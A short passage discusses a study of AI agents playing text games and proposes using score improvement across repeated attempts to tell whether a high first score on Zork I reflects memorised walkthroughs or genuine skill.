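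The study did not test whether the agents already knew the games, so it doesn't separate recall from skill. Its design could help separate the two in text games. A player who works a game out should start with a low score and improve with each attempt, while one who knows the walkthrough should score well the first time and improve little after that. If an agent scored high on its first attempt at *Zork I*, but started low and improved steadily on a new game of similar difficulty, that would be strong evidence that its first *Zork I* score came from memory.
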